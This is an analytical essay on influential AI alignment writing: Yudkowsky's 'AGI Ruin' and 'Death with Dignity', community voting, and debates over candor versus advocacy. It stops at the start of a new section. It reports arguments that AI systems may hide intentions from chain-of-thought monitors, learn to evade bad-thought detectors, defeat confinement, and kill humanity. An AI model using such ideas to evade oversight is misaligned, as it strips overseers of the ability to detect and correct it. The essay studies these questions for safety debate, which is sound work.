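# Research, Strategy and Advocacy in Influential AI Alignment Essays

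## The essays and the dispute over their form

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers write papers about it, but much of the best-known writing on the subject consists of informal essays on blogs, discussion sites and company websites. In many of these essays the writer explains why a technical problem is hard, says how likely a catastrophe is, and tells researchers or governments what to do about it. The most prominent example is "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a June 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, will kill everyone. People who work on alignment disagree about the conclusions of such essays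 and about whether this is a good way to write.

The essay form matters because so much of the field's case rests on it. In August 2022 the research group AI Impacts compiled a bibliography titled *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI*. Eight of its nineteen entries are blog posts, forum posts or collections of them, and four are books. One of the eight is a comment under somebody else's post. AI Impacts marked the list as incomplete, so the proportions are rough.

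### Where people publish, and what P(doom) means

Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in 2009 as a discussion site about reasoning, decision-making and AI. Registered users post essays there, and readers vote them up or down. In 2018 the team behind LessWrong opened a companion site for researchers, the Alignment Forum. According to the Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 vetted members could post without review, other people's submissions waited up to three days for a decision, and everything on the Forum also appeared on LessWrong. The founders judged that immediate publication and ratings by readers would serve a young field better than journals and conferences.

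The Forum has a broad scope, from technical models of agency to "the strategic landscape". Its rule of thumb for a contribution is whether a researcher would bring it up with a colleague in the lab. Researchers talk to colleagues about both training methods and what governments ought to do, so a post that combines the two is within the rules. Early users seem to have wanted some of this breadth. When 34 of them rated categories of content from 1 to 5, informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1, close behind new machine-learning research at 4.2.

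P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, but that need not mean extinction. Because people use different definitions and time limits, their numbers are often not comparable.

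### What a mixed essay combines

A mixed essay is an informal piece that combines research argument, a stated probability or prediction of catastrophe, and strategic recommendations. It usually includes advocacy too, since writers who recommend something tend to want readers to do it. The four sentences in the right-hand column are invented, and all could appear in the same essay.

| Ingredient | Definition | Invented example |
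|---|---|---|
| Research argument | Reasons for a claim about how AI systems work or will work, in a form that others can check | "Human graders reward answers that look right, so training will favor models that hide their mistakes." |
| Credence | A person's degree of belief in a claim, as a probability | "I put the chance that AI kills most people this century at 30 percent." |
| Strategic recommendation | A claim about what researchers, companies or governments should do | "Governments should ban larger models until companies can detect that kind of hiding." |
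| Advocacy | Writing that aims to bring readers to a belief or an action, whether or not it is accurate and fair | "If you love your children, call your senator tonight." |

A reader has to test each of these differently. Someone who doubts the claim about graders can train a model and check. No such experiment can test the 30 percent figure, which sums up dozens of judgments that the writer may never have written down, but a reader can ask what went into it and whether the writer is sincere. The case for the proposed ban depends on the claim about graders, and also on whether governments could enforce a ban, what society would give up, and how much risk it ought to accept.

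Unlike the rest, advocacy is a purpose, and any kind of sentence can serve it. Someone who gives a figure of 30 percent in a survey is reporting it, while a speaker who gives the same figure at a rally is using it to raise alarm. Calling someone a campaigner does not imply that they are dishonest. They can be accurate and fair, but the definition does not require it.

### Candor without persuasion, persuasion without candor

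Candor means stating what one believes, including unwelcome conclusions and how confident one is. It can occur without advocacy, and advocacy without it, though the two are easily confused because the essays best known for bluntness were also written to persuade. A researcher who tells a survey that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, and then goes back to work, has been candid without trying to persuade anyone. A lobbyist who privately expects extinction, but asks Congress only for a law on incident reports because that sounds reasonable, is persuading people while hiding a belief.

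Coxon accused people inside the AI companies of behaving somewhat like the lobbyist. In the resignation post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes at length, Coxon alleges that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they grow more capable), added that more senior employees are generally more worried. In the replies Axios quotes, Hubinger and Marks confirm that people at Anthropic hold these fears, but neither directly addresses the softened phrasing, so the public has only one former employee's word for it.

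Hubinger's post candidly stated a belief and a number, but many outsiders read it as a communications blunder, or as fear marketing by a company weeks away from selling shares to the public. Readers unfamiliar with the habit of sharing such numbers had to guess at the motive, and some took the post for advocacy.

### The vote on the posts of 2022

The clearest sign of how highly LessWrong members regard mixed essays is their annual review, in which they vote each winter on which posts at least a year old mattered. The review of 2022 posts ran from December 2023 to the end of January 2024. According to the announcement, *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, a post needed two preliminary votes to become eligible for review, and then at least one written review to reach the final ballot. Each voter had 500 points. Marking a post as good (a score of 1) used 1 point, as quite important (4) used 10, and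 as a crucial piece of intellectual progress (9) used 45. A voter could therefore give eleven top scores before all of their votes began to lose weight.

Members had published 5,330 posts in 2022. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* shows 579 receiving nominations, 363 going forward to the review phase and 168, about 3 percent of the year's output, reaching the final vote. These four came out on top:

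1. "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", by Yudkowsky.
2. "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", also by Yudkowsky, on how to act when one expects to fail.
3. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a reply to "AGI Ruin" by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
4. "Let's think about slowing down AI", by Katja Grace, the primary author of the AI Impacts bibliography.

More conventional research finished lower. "Reward is not the optimization target", an argument about what reinforcement learning does to a model, came fifth. "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking" and "Toy Models of Superposition", two studies of what happens inside small neural networks, came 31st and 73rd. Other responses to "AGI Ruin" ranked lower still, with "On A List of Lethalities" 113th and a post collecting the views of Google DeepMind's alignment team on Yudkowsky's arguments 116th.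 LessWrong gives the top fifty posts a special display, so a newcomer who starts there will find Yudkowsky's claims and Christiano's reply but may never see the DeepMind team's views.

The vote measures how important established members of one small community thought a post was, with a year or more of hindsight. Only people with accounts from before January 2022 could vote, and the previous year's review drew 238 voters, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. Tactical voting may have affected the scores slightly. A commenter on *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* points out that voters gain a little influence by giving many posts a score of minus one, and recalls some people saying they had done so. That would lower scores across the board, so it probably doesn't explain who came first.

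The ranking shows that this community counts mixed essays among its most important work, which is reason enough to ask whether the form serves it well. High scores do not amount to agreement. Christiano's post disputes much of the essay two places above it, yet a voter could consistently give both the top score. The ranking also cannot establish that the claims are true, because although the organizers asked reviewers whether a post's claims were accurate, nobody in January 2024 could check a forecast of extinction. The result is also weak evidence about the form itself. Yudkowsky founded the site, readers had turned heavily toward AI during 2022, and the subject was human survival. Any of these might have put "AGI Ruin" in first place even if he had split it into a technical paper and a separate manifesto.

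### Essays since 2022

The form has since spread well beyond LessWrong, to former employees of AI companies, to skeptics and eventually to the people running the companies.

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, publishes "Situational Awareness", on the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).
- April 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues publish "AI 2027", a scenario of how that race might go.
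- April 2025: The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the opposing case that AI resembles electricity or the internet.
- August 2025: Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues' *The Problem* (2025) brings MIRI's introduction to extinction risk to LessWrong.
- January 2026: Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* treats powerful AI as a dangerous rite of passage for humanity.
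- September 2026: Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, asks for slowdowns.
- September 2026: Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" calls on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly.
- September 2026: Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) looks back on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of 2025.
- December 2026: Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) argues against plans to let AI systems take charge.

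Readers cite these essays much as they would cite research. In January 2026, a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future (2026) named "The Adolescence of Technology" and "AI 2027" as analyses that make clear how extinction could come about. The essays also draw at least formal support from powerful people. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, attacks Amodei's September essay but reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly co-signed it.

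*An Alien Mind* combines a research argument with a forecast and policy recommendations. The research argument concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning in words that a model produces on the way to an answer. OpenAI trains on the results of that reasoning but tries not to train on the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there and people can read it for warning signs. Pachocki reports that this check is growing less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without putting it into words. He gives his credence in words, as "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development. His recommendations include international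 coordination and voluntary slowdowns until the companies share common safety standards.

The call for slowdowns relies on the claim about monitoring, and would be weaker if companies could still trust what they read in the chain of thought. Presenting both in one essay has the advantage of showing skeptics which claim to challenge. However, Pachocki cites OpenAI's own evaluations as evidence of the decline in monitoring without giving any figures from them, so a reader of the essay alone must take its central technical claim on trust.

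The boundary between research and strategy is easier to see in *The Problem*. Bensinger and colleagues list five key points. The first four are about AI: its abilities have no ceiling at the human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and building such a system would be lethally dangerous. The fifth is that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. A reader could accept the first four and still not know whether the fifth is right, because it depends on how governments behave.

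### Two questions in dispute

One dispute is over whether candor about personal views is a strength of this culture. Those who think so can point to Coxon's allegation that insiders tone down their fears for the press. If that is true, the public knows less than it should about what the builders of AI expect. Others worry about deference, the habit of adopting a belief because someone trusted holds it, without assessing the reasons oneself. For example, a famous writer's estimate of 95 percent may spread much further than the argument for it.

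The other dispute is about whether mixing persuasion with research argument harms both. Researchers might keep quiet about their doubts over a technical step because questioning it would look like opposing the cause, and a senator who notices the advocacy might begin to discount the evidence too.

Whether researchers should be frank about their beliefs is a separate question from whether they should combine technical argument and advocacy in one essay. Someone can hold that researchers should state every belief they have, including numerical estimates, but keep the technical case and the appeal in separate documents. On that view, "AGI Ruin" is admirable for its frankness but a poor model for later essays. A defender of the form must show both that frankness is good and that the argument, the verdict and the call to action work better together than separately.

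## What "AGI Ruin" and "Death with Dignity" contain

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), posted on LessWrong on June 5, is a list of 43 numbered points with a preamble. Yudkowsky apologizes for the form in the first few lines. He says he tried several times to write an organized case and failed, because people have different ideas about why humanity would survive, and some get loudly upset if he doesn't answer theirs first. He therefore published "a poorly organized list of individual rants" rather than nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin* (2022), called it the definitive list of "Eliezer Rants", and another reader wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* after finding the original too long and too disorganized.

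Yudkowsky wrote "AGI Ruin" for people who already accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality is the idea that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. He tells everyone else to find a different introduction. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later attempt at one, describes Yudkowsky's list as long and more focused on open technical problems than on the basics. In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of "AGI Ruin" asked readers to treat it as the first draft of a business plan for saving the world rather than as outreach.

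### Three kinds of claim

Points 1 to 9 concern humanity's situation, points 10 to 36 concern AI systems, and points 37 to 43 concern the people who work on alignment.

| Points | What Yudkowsky argues | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Somebody must align a very powerful system, soon, at the first attempt | Strategic constraint |
| 10–15 | Good behavior in safe training may not carry over to dangerous situations | Technical difficulty |
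| 16–24 | Training a system on a goal does not make it want that goal | Technical difficulty |
| 25–33 | People cannot read an advanced AI's thoughts or check its plans | Technical difficulty |
| 34–36 | Confining AIs, or playing them off against one another, will fail | Technical difficulty |
| 37–43 | The field is making no real progress and has no plan | Judgment on people |

The sorting is rough. Point 1 is about what AI can do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself, so Yudkowsky expects that AI won't stop at the human level. Point 26, in the middle of the technical group, is about rivalry between companies. He argues that if DeepMind found that its system was planning to kill people and refused to run it, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world two years later.

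Point 3 is about what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he argues that this stops working above a certain level of ability, because a misaligned system that can kill everyone will do so, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Researchers can experiment freely on weaker systems, but eventually they have to run the first one that is deadly if they got it wrong. He attributes most of the danger to this, and thinks that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. He repeated the argument for a general audience in *Time*, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, where he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. How bad the problem is depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, and points 10 to 15 give his reasons for thinking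 they will learn too little.

In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that repeatedly adjusting a model to score better on some measure doesn't make that measure the model's goal. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet people want many other things and eventually invented contraception. He admits that this is a single case, but says it is the only one in which an optimization process has produced general intelligence. The argument depends on whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network, is similar enough to natural selection. In point 15, he raises the objection that it isn't, and responds mainly by describing the biases of the sort of reader who would make it.

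Still, researchers can investigate point 16 by training models and observing what the models pursue in unfamiliar situations. They can also accept some of the technical points without sharing Yudkowsky's outlook. According to point 27, a developer who trains a model against a detector of bad thoughts is partly training it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. OpenAI's policy of not training on the chain of thought, which Pachocki described in 2026, follows the same reasoning.

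Other technical points are too loosely worded to check. Point 25, for example, is that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the huge arrays of numbers that make up a model. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc wished that Yudkowsky had named a level of understanding he expected researchers never to reach. A commenter found a rough test of this kind in a prediction market that Yudkowsky opened in September 2022. The market was on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would find inside a language model a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to the AI and cognitive science of 2006. Yudkowsky bet the probability down to 25 percent.

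The points about people are harder still to assess. In point 38, Yudkowsky asserts that AI safety is making no real progress on the problems that matter. He attributes this to researchers choosing problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, and to the field having no way to recognize real progress. He predicts that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. The incentive he describes exists in most of academia, and he may be right about its effect, but he names no paper or research program that shows it, so a reader who doubts point 38 would have to review the whole field to check it.

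In point 41 he writes that reading the list cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher. That requires the ability to have written it unprompted, which makes someone "a peer of its author". He concedes that some of his analysis must be mistaken, but says that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list, and that apparently nobody else had written one. By that standard, critics who had not already produced a similar list are poorly qualified to correct his.

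The inference from "nobody wrote it" to "nobody could" is weak. Yudkowsky considers one other explanation, that some people had the knowledge but couldn't write clearly. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum offered another. They had kept quiet about part of the subject because they feared giving bad actors ideas and assumed that more capable people were already considering it in private.

### What rests on the pivotal act

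A pivotal act, in Yudkowsky's usage, is one large action, done with a powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. He arrives at the need for it in three steps:

1. Computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms spreads. Two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too (point 4).
2. A group that builds only a weak, safe system has done nothing about the other five. A sponge is also very safe, he remarks, and it doesn't stop Facebook (point 5).
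3. So the first group must use its AI to stop the rest while it still has a lead (point 6).

Several later points take this conclusion as a premise. In point 7 Yudkowsky argues that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. He concludes in point 9 that the builders will have to run a system that could kill everyone and rely on its design to prevent that, much as nuclear reactor operators rely on design to prevent a meltdown. In point 11 he adds that nobody can rehearse such an act a thousand times, so the AI's good behavior has to carry over from training to something it has never done. In point 30 he argues that humans won't be able to check the plan beforehand, because they need the AI to think of a plan that they couldn't.

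Someone who rejects point 6 has much less reason to believe these four. If governments could hold the other groups back for twenty years, the leading company could give its systems modest jobs, check the results and build up experience, without ever having to stake everything on one enormous task. Parts of the four points would still hold, since people may struggle to predict the effects of a smarter system's output, whatever the task (points 28 and 29). Point 16 would be unaffected because it doesn't involve pivotal acts. Point 10, that safe training has to carry over to dangerous conditions, would also still apply as long as anyone ever runs a dangerous system.

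Point 6 depends on how AI develops. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that many alignment researchers expect gradual progress, with no project far ahead of its competitors and with smaller disasters giving warning before any system could destroy the world. If they are right, years of supervising AI systems, catching failures early and sharing good practice would do the work that Yudkowsky assigns to a single act. In the same discussion, the blogger Scott Alexander took a middle position. He wrote that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that if a well-meaning team finds it can perform one, then AI is moving very fast and regulation has failed, and perhaps the team should act. Alexander considers this an unusual situation, while Yudkowsky thinks it is the only one in which anybody survives.

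In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Yudkowsky had allowed for such a halt in 2022, but only as an exception. Point 4 says the time limit would lift if progress in both hardware and software were severely halted across the whole Earth. Two years later, something like this was the main hope of the organization he founded. Anyone who rejected the whole list in 2022 because they disliked pivotal acts was therefore rejecting its technical points over a premise that MIRI's newer strategy doesn't need.

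### Where the near-certainty comes from

In the preamble to "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky writes that people are not on course, with the techniques they actually have, to build a powerful AI that would do better than killing everyone "with probability roughly 1". He stresses how little he is asking for. He would accept a useful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he will count alignment as solved if there are any survivors.

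"AGI Ruin" doesn't give a probability of catastrophe for any of its 43 points, and it doesn't combine the points into an overall probability. Combining them would be hard because the result depends on how the points are related. If each of the 27 technical points had a 10 percent chance of being fatal and the dangers were independent, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.9²⁷, or about 6 percent. If they were all symptoms of one underlying problem, so that either every one was fatal or none was, the chance would be 90 percent. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, because several of the points are closely related. Points 10, 12, 13 and 14, for example, all concern behavior that changes as a system becomes more capable.

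The strategic points combine differently because each depends on the one before. If points 4, 5, 6 and 7 were each 80 percent likely given the previous ones, the probability that all four hold would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Adding points to a list can therefore raise or lower the overall probability, depending on how the points are connected, and Yudkowsky's format doesn't show those connections.

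Yudkowsky claims that some points are sufficient on their own, but only for rejecting proposals. He says point 16, for example, is enough "to trash entire categories of naive alignment proposals". To conclude that humanity will go extinct, he also needs the premise that nobody will come up with a better proposal in time. The technical points can't establish this premise, because he denies in the preamble that alignment is impossible. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The premise has to rest on the time limit in point 4 and on his assertions in points 38 and 42 that the field is getting nowhere and that there is no plan. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on the judgments for which he offers the least evidence.

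The estimate could still be correct. Experienced people often judge a project hopeless without doing a calculation, and some of them are right. But the list gives a reader who accepts every technical point no reason to prefer 99 percent to 60. A commenter on "Death with Dignity" asked Yudkowsky whether his pessimism came mostly from expecting AGI soon or from the difficulty of alignment. A colleague at MIRI answered that it sounded more like the difficulty, but did not know.

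### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI. An AI would design microscopic machines that spread over the Earth, find the chips and destroy them. He explains in point 6 that every pivotal act he knows of lies far outside what people consider acceptable to propose. He picked this one because, if somebody asks how he dares suggest it, he can answer that he doesn't actually advocate it and that it is only a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need. He adds that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the correct answer and he couldn't give that denial.

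Yudkowsky is managing his audience here, and he is candid about it. If he wanted only to calm people down, he would not have printed his reason for choosing the example, since it makes his denial less convincing. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking whether a method could align a system able to destroy every GPU in the world. He writes that many clever-sounding ideas fail, either because the resulting system would be too weak or because the method would not work on one that was strong enough.

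Yudkowsky is less candid about what he would do instead. In a LessWrong exchange about the same example, he mentioned "the least difficult pivotal act I can currently see" without saying what it was. The other person asked whether he planned to tell those who would benefit from knowing, perhaps in some deniable way. There may be good reasons for silence, such as not wanting a reckless company to try it. Yudkowsky also said in the exchange that he could not see any of the big AI labs or their governments knowingly going along with a pivotal act, and that he did not know how to solve that problem.

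Yudkowsky doesn't name the easiest sufficient act he can see, which weakens point 7 because readers have to take part of it on trust. To judge whether any act is both safe and sufficient, they need to know how much power the easiest sufficient act would take. The example of burning all GPUs doesn't show how much, because he chose it for being harder than necessary. He calls it a mild overestimate in the essay, but in the exchange he called it a huge alignment problem compared with the easiest act he could see.

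The prepared denial didn't reassure everyone either. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that someone might actually try to burn the GPUs with an unaligned AI, that the talk would encourage companies to race, and that it made people in AI safety look like supervillains. A commenter on *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* wanted the whole section on pivotal acts removed before any technology executive or general read it. The summary's writer kept the section because it was a key part of the original, but replaced the GPU example with a general description of an action that reduces existential risk. That version is less alarming, but it gives policymakers little idea of how drastic an action Yudkowsky has in mind.

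### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on April 1, 2022, two months before "AGI Ruin". He begins by declaring it obvious that humanity isn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He suggests that, since survival is out of reach, people work to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". The post has far less technical argument than "AGI Ruin" and is mostly about how to think and behave if one already believes its conclusion.

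In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits, using the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the number of bits is log₂(p / (1 − p)). A project that raises p from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds about one bit, and so does one that raises it from 50 to 67 percent. Anything that improves the chance of survival adds dignity, so his practical advice is to keep working, which is nearly the opposite of what the title suggests.

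The scale also makes it easier for people with different forecasts to agree on the value of a result. One commenter imagined a research breakthrough that cut their own estimate of the risk from 20 to 10 percent, and Yudkowsky's from 99 to 98 percent. The first improvement is ten times the second in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in bits, at about 1.2 and 1.0.

The reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, the diagnosis that humanity is very likely doomed and the goal of maximizing the log odds of survival. But it describes the attitude of "dying with dignity" as depressing and says it would not help achieve that goal.

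Most of the post consists of questions from an imaginary reader, numbered Q1 to Q6, with Yudkowsky's answers. He argues that people shouldn't stake everything on a clever scheme on the grounds that all is otherwise lost, because those who allow themselves one convenient assumption soon make another and end up planning for a world that doesn't exist. He also advises against running through the streets wailing, because the public would come to associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions. He rejects lying to keep everyone calm, because if good people lied, nobody could rely on their word, and they could no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. Although Yudkowsky recommends honesty, his answer about wailing concerns how the belief looks to outsiders.

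The question-and-answer format of "Death with Dignity" lets Yudkowsky choose the objections and set the tone. When the imaginary reader argues for lying, he first replies that the reader should never reason with expected utilities again. He gives the argument about trust only after several more exchanges.

In Q6 of "Death with Dignity", the reader asks whether the whole post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky has just said that people who might panic should have an easy line of retreat, and he offers one by answering, "Why, of course!" He then qualifies this by calling the post a preview of what he might need to say later, if matters really get that desperate. The reader asks how to decide which version to believe, and he answers, by figuring out what is true.

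Many readers couldn't tell what Yudkowsky was asserting. The post drew more than 500 comments, some of which debated whether Q6 was a lie. One commenter said it was, if Yudkowsky really thought things were this desperate. Someone replied that lies are meant to deceive, so a false statement everyone recognizes as false doesn't count, especially on April 1. This prompted the question of what exactly everyone had recognized. Another commenter defended the answer as a courtesy to those who would rather not believe him. A harsher critic saw plausible deniability for extreme claims with little support, and complained that the title announced a new strategy for MIRI while the text described no change in its work.

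Rob Bensinger, who ran MIRI's communications, then posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed. He wrote that the title and the answer to Q6 were jokes and that everything else was an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views, allowing for colloquial phrases such as a "0%" chance of survival. MIRI had not given up, and did not require its researchers to adopt the post's attitude or pessimism. When Bensinger surveyed them a year earlier, the five who answered put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Five answers can't represent the whole staff, but they show that not everyone at MIRI shared the post's near-certainty.

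The clarification was one comment among hundreds, but regular readers had other clues. Yudkowsky had recommended "trying to die with more dignity" in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, and he used the same language in "AGI Ruin". He did not present it as a joke either time. Newcomers lacked this context. One of them, who had clicked on the post after recognizing Yudkowsky's name, asked in the comments why everyone there agreed that AI would inevitably kill off humanity. The first person to answer said that they did not all agree on this.

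## The case for authors saying everything they believe

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is the best-known advocate of candor about AI risk. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. Soares and others give four arguments for candor, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

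Nobody applies the principle to every belief. The blog post *On lies and liars* criticized people who keep their most relevant opinions private. A commenter responded by asking the writer for the five political opinions most likely to get them in trouble with family, employers or the government. A defensible version of the principle covers only beliefs that bear on the subject, such as how bad the danger is and what the author would do about it.

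### An expert's conclusion is information

This argument has two premises. The first is that someone who has studied AI for years knows more than they can fit into an essay, so their overall conclusion gives readers information that the printed reasons don't. The second is that politicians and voters, who usually can't check the reasons, infer what experts believe from what experts choose to talk about. A senator whose adviser mentions only AI-designed bioweapons will assume that the adviser worries about those most. If the adviser is more afraid of AI systems taking over, the senator now has a false belief, even though everything the adviser said was true.

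Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour (2023), who ran the AI company Conjecture, took this further in "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They had met many people who wanted AGI development to stop but thought this politically impossible, so they campaigned for something milder and kept quiet about their real view. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs, whatever the speaker intends. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, under which a company keeps building more capable models but promises stronger safeguards as the danger grows. They complained that, because of this support, people kept telling them that most of the AI safety community opposed a halt.

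A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this stretches the word "lying" to put the other side on the defensive. The reader pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. They would be dishonest only if they misrepresented their preference. The argument from information therefore permits compromise, as long as people don't hide it.

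Leahy and Alfour also had to guess what other people secretly believed. They accused Paul Christiano of "the loudest silence". In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said the risk would be lower if everyone could agree to build AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically hard. Another commenter doubted that the people being criticized held the belief attributed to them, since many of them thought measures other than a pause could bring the risk below 10 percent.

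Defenders of discretion often say that policy experts would give their real opinion if asked directly. One commenter compared this claim with a Senate hearing at which Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, how much risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, then recommended third-party tests, audits and oversight of where large amounts of computing power go. The commenter thought this answer didn't reflect Matheny's beliefs, but someone else replied that calling "I don't know" a lie is a stretch. Outsiders can't distinguish an evasive expert from an uncertain one, so experts who do have a view have good reason to state it.

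The commenter who defended Matheny's answer wanted researchers to say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, but not to endorse a general pause. The commenter thought climate scientists had helped their cause by calling warming a real danger, and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it, but offered no evidence for this. Still, the argument from information is weaker for recommendations than for warnings, because knowing how neural networks behave doesn't make someone an expert on treaties.

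### Strategy decides which technical problem matters

Rob Bensinger defended "AGI Ruin" on the Effective Altruism Forum by arguing that whether an alignment method is good enough depends on what the AI has to do. That in turn depends on how many rival groups there are, how quickly they are catching up, and whether governments can restrain them. A researcher who leaves those questions out hasn't finished describing the technical problem. A method that keeps an AI proofreader honest may be useless for an AI that must disable every competitor, and experiments on neural networks can't show which of the two humanity will need.

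Bensinger thinks the field lost years by ignoring this. By his account, many people on LessWrong thought it obvious that if several groups built AGI, at least one would destroy the world, yet they mostly failed to ask how the first group could prevent that. He blames this partly on a habit of treating alignment as an enjoyable puzzle, and partly on a wish to seem respectable, which made pivotal acts embarrassing to discuss. One reply was that researchers who expected gradual progress could have been planning even though they didn't discuss pivotal acts.

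That reply supports Bensinger's wider point. The two camps worked on different technical problems because they had different forecasts, and readers could see this only after both had stated them. But an author can state such assumptions in a few sentences without advocating anything. Defenders of the mixed essay can answer that somebody has to argue for the assumptions too, since they determine which research is worth doing. This is a good reason to include strategic premises in technical writing, but a much weaker reason to add a probability of extinction or an appeal to voters.

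### Listeners notice evasion

The premises are that people can tell when a speaker's proposals don't match the speaker's fears, and that they then trust the speaker less. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page written with Yudkowsky for their book's website, Soares argues that anyone who presents a secondary worry as their main one will sound slightly off, because the reasons they privately consider it secondary will also leave gaps in their case. Listeners will decide that the speaker is confused or isn't being honest with them. He adds that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorists wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to move the public's concern gradually from familiar issues to extinction.

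Soares uses "courage" to mean saying things plainly, which he considers compatible with being polite and with telling a senator that they are free to disagree. The six examples paraphrased here are from his comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*.

| Soares's verdict | Statement | Who is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Courageous | The race to superintelligence is absurdly risky, and humanity shouldn't be running it. | Someone who believes it |
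| Courageous | This risk isn't tiny. I think it is the thing most likely to kill you. | Someone who believes it |
| Courageous | Ideally every AI company would shut down, but I'm building this because I expect to do it better than the next person. | A developer for whom this is true |
| Cowardly | We all agree that terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons from AI. | Someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger |
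| Cowardly | Even a very small chance deserves attention when so much is at stake. | Someone who thinks the danger is substantial |
| Cowardly | In rare, extreme cases these companies endanger civilization, and they should manage that. | Someone who thinks the danger is substantial |

Soares condemns the three cowardly statements only because of who makes them. A biosecurity expert who worries most about terrorists can talk about terrorists with a clear conscience. Soares's standard is candor rather than good behavior, since he suspects that the developer's conduct is a bit cowardly but admires the admission.

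Soares cites no experiment in which listeners detected this sort of softening. A commenter from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, said the group had hoped that people who joined over other issues would later come to care about extinction. The organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter concluded that extinction should come first in everything PauseAI does, but didn't know why the earlier approach had failed. The artists may have sensed another motive or simply had no interest in AI safety.

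### Each worrier thinks they are alone

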